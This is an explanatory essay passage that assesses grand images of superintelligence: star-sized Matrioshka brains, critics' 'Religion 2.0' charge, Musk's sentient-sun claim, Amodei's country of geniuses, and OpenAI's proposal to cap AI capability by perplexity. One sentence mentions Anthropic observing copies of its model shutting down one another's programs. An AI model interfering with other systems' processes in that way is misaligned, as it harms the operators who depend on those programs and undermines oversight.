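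There is less psychological evidence on whether a picture of a star-sized mind would make nearer-term AI seem more or less impressive. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Picturing a giant mind might likewise raise people's estimates of what AI will soon do, or it might lower them by making a data centre look feeble in comparison.

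The experiments on headlines and large numbers did not involve star-sized minds, and nobody appears to have published one that did. Researchers could run one inexpensively by describing a Matrioshka brain to one group and a data centre full of capable AI agents to another, then asking both the same questions about the next five years. They could also ask how much smarter a machine becomes when its power doubles, to test whether imagining a Matrioshka brain leads people to confuse power with intelligence.

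### Religion 2.0

Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He said atheists can accept it because they imagine building a god instead of starting with one. In his account, the machine knows everything, can do anything, and turns out to be either kind or diabolical, while its prophets say that time is short and that they need money. He counted four ways it is supposed to make people immortal, including backups kept by whoever is running our simulation. Grba adds that many such stories would mean the same thing if "superintelligence" were replaced with "magic" or "deity".

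These images do resemble religious ideas, and some of the resemblance may be inherited. Teilhard expected his planetary mind to end in union with God, and Fisher and Severini mention a possible historical link between his ideas and later forecasts of a technological singularity. They also report that Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a film-maker asked him whether God exists.

However, a claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. He called this fear of the end of the world legitimate, and the physicists dealt with it by calculating whether it could happen.

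Some claims about giant minds can be checked by calculation. Wright showed that the inner shells in Bradbury's nested design would not increase the number of bits that a computer built around a star could erase. Grba's substitution of a deity for the giant mind fails here, because the calculation requires a surface temperature and a deity has none. Grba also accuses writers on existential risk of ignoring the limits of computation and materials, which is unfair to Sandberg, who has spent years calculating them. The substitution works much better on claims about what a galactic mind would want or how wise it would be, because nobody can calculate either.

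Cegłowski recommended judging the believers from outside as well as weighing their arguments. He suggested that if visitors in robes bring an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, the robes are a good reason to send them away. That is sensible advice for someone who can't check the case, and in 2016 he could fairly describe AI risk as inaccessible to experiment. Since then, Anthropic has watched copies of its own model shut down one another's programs, so people can now judge some of the claims by evidence as well as by who believes them.

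### Leaving out the middle

Fisher and Severini set out what someone must believe in order to expect that AI will soon transform society:

1. A machine can be intelligent, and we would recognise it if it were.
2. Patterns from the distant past are a good guide to the future.
3. Technology will keep improving exponentially.

They consider this a heavy burden of proof, especially for anyone who calls the outcome inevitable. A vivid endpoint makes that burden easy to forget. Vinge wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict the processes that would lead to the singularity, but he called them "not important".

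The historian Henry Adams had made a similar leap in the 1900s. He noticed how quickly coal production was doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have misused curves too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected growth to stop at about 72 percent of people. Fisher and Severini point out that internet use in the United States has passed 90 percent.

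AI Now applies the complaint to current politics, arguing that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to say how the fix would work, while promoters of AGI often say only that everything will change. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down data centres' harm to the climate by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. If that is the whole argument, it leaves out who would build the power stations, who would pay, and which governments would agree.

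The complaint is fair about most popular uses of giant minds, but less fair about the technical work behind them. Armstrong and Sandberg listed the steps for taking Mercury apart and stated their assumptions about automation. Their 31-year estimate becomes misleading when people repeat it without those assumptions.

Some of the critics' own assumptions have also failed. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that an AI trained on what people do will not do better than people. AI Now endorsed the view that AI can only remix what humans have made. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 is strong evidence against both claims. It weakens one reason to think that progress would soon stop, though it doesn't show that progress will stay exponential.

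Fisher and Severini's most useful warning is that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and governments that believe this will race to get it first. A forecast of a galaxy full of machines could affect people in the same way if they thought that future was inevitable.

### A millionth of the Sun

Cegłowski accepted that nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person, or sixty thousand times as smart. But he rejected the habit of treating intelligence like processor speed, when nobody can define it well enough to say that it can be maximised. Grba makes the same objection to talk of "levels" of artificial intelligence.

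In June 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, gave an unusually clear example of this habit when he predicted in a post that AI running on a millionth of the Sun's power would have over a million times the intelligence of humanity. The claim made headlines, including Business Today's *'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'* (2026).

A millionth of the Sun's power is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, about 2.3 billion times the 1.7 × 10¹¹ watts that all human brains use together. If intelligence were proportional to power, Musk's figure would be true but some 2,000 times too low. He may have taken it from a comparison he had made in February, which Capital Brief quotes, that a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what our civilisation uses. That energy comparison is correct, since the ratio is about 20 million.

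On a more generous reading, Musk meant the number of human minds a computer could imitate. That number depends on how much computing a brain does. Suppose the computers are a million times less efficient than the Landauer limit, which is a little better than today's. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 1,000 erasures per operation, they could run more than ten million human populations. If it performs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, with 128 erasures per operation, they could run only about 20,000. Musk's claim is right on the first estimate and wrong on the second, but on either estimate, running more human minds would not necessarily produce a more intelligent one.

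Far better programs would also make an ordinary data centre more intelligent, so Musk could not justify a figure based on sunlight by saying that he expects such programs.

The post fitted SpaceX's plans. On 2 February SpaceX had acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. Musk explained the merger in a signed memo that, according to Scientific American, appeared on SpaceX's website. He gave its purpose as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In another passage, quoted by Telecompetitor, he described a million satellites working as data centres as a first step towards "a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the full power of its star.

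The table compares the plans with the goal by showing how long it would take to collect a millionth of the Sun's power at various constant rates, if no satellite ever wore out.

| New computing power each year | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach a millionth of the Sun's power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | Musk's memo, an early goal | 3.8 billion years |
| 1 terawatt | Musk's memo, launching from Earth | 380 million years |
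| 100 terawatts | A condition of Musk's pay | 3.8 million years |
| 1,000 terawatts | Musk's memo, launching from the Moon | 380,000 years |

Universe Today quotes Musk's claim that launches from the Moon, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, would "harness a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At the higher rate, reaching one percent would take 3.8 billion years, but it would take only about 32 years if the lunar factories doubled their output every year. The timescale therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the factories can multiply, which is also the weak point of the plan to dismantle Mercury.

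Musk's other claim for the lunar launches, that they would let us "meaningfully ascend the Kardashev scale", is true on Sagan's version of the scale. A single year's output at the higher rate would raise humanity's score from 0.73 to 0.90, though that output would be only about one part in 380 billion of the Sun's power. Because the scale is logarithmic, a civilisation can get most of the way to Type 1 while using almost none of its star's power.

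SpaceX had an obvious reason to want people to believe in all this, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) about two weeks before Musk's June post. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) reports that Musk stands to receive shares worth about $154 billion if orbital data centres deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year and the company's market value reaches about $6.6 trillion. A hundred terawatts is five times the power humanity uses now. Universe Today reported that industry observers suspected the merger and the satellite plan were partly meant to raise interest in the shares.

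SpaceX gave investors a more sober account, telling them that orbital AI computing relies on unproven technology and might never be profitable, as Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April. US law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't show that Musk privately doubts the plan. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX intends to start launching the satellites as early as 2028, a target outsiders will be able to check.

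The motive for promotion is therefore well documented, but there is no evidence that the sentient sun persuaded anyone to buy shares. In a wider version of the complaint, AI Now argues that warnings about existential risk also help the industry, because they make AI look all-powerful. This version is harder to test, because if boasts and warnings both count as promotion, almost nothing a company says about advanced AI could count against it.

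### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a much nearer reference point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, with millions of copies running at once. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He expected it to achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years.

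This image is also good publicity for the company that hopes to build such an AI. AI Now lists it among the industry's grand images, and Grba calls the essay misleading and self-serving. But people can check much of what it describes. Amodei wrote that the AI would prove unsolved theorems, and AI has now done that. Others can count the copies, time their work and compare it with experts' work. In the 2030s they can see whether biology has sped up as he predicted. Nobody can make these checks on a Matrioshka brain, for which the things to check are its power supply, temperature and signal delays.

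Amodei also explained what would slow his geniuses down. Experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits change slowly. He thought the geniuses would find ways around many of these obstacles, but not immediately. Arguments that start from a star-sized mind tend to leave out these obstacles, because a mind that can dismantle planets has presumably overcome them.

People who expect rapid industrial growth complain that the image of a country of geniuses in a data centre is too tame, because the geniuses would soon be running robot factories. Amodei does allow the AI to control existing machines and perhaps design its own, but the most hopeful growth rate he discusses is about 20 percent a year in developing countries, which would make an economy six times as large in a decade. Binder thinks an economy could double every year, which would make it a thousand times as large in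 the same time.

The complaint is reasonable for forecasts of the world in 2040. It matters less for the next few years, when most of what AI does will still happen on computers. Denain and Ho imagine a billion expert-level AIs and ask the forecaster to state what equipment those AIs control, so their thought experiment can cover both periods.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In late November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested directly measuring the gap between human and AI ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

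Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the loss, the average error that scaling laws describe:

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure its perplexity on an agreed text and get the same answer. Perplexity therefore has a great advantage over "a million times humanity's intelligence", which nobody knows how to measure.

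On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing programs or proving theorems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more powerful.

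An AI's lead over people at predicting text is also a poor guide to how far it exceeds them at anything else. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. That model was far below human ability in most other ways.

A giant mind's perplexity would also be only a little lower than an existing language model's. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, the model Chinchilla had a perplexity of about 7.0 on its training text. A model trained with 10²⁰ times as much computing power would score about 5.4, and no model of any size could score noticeably lower.
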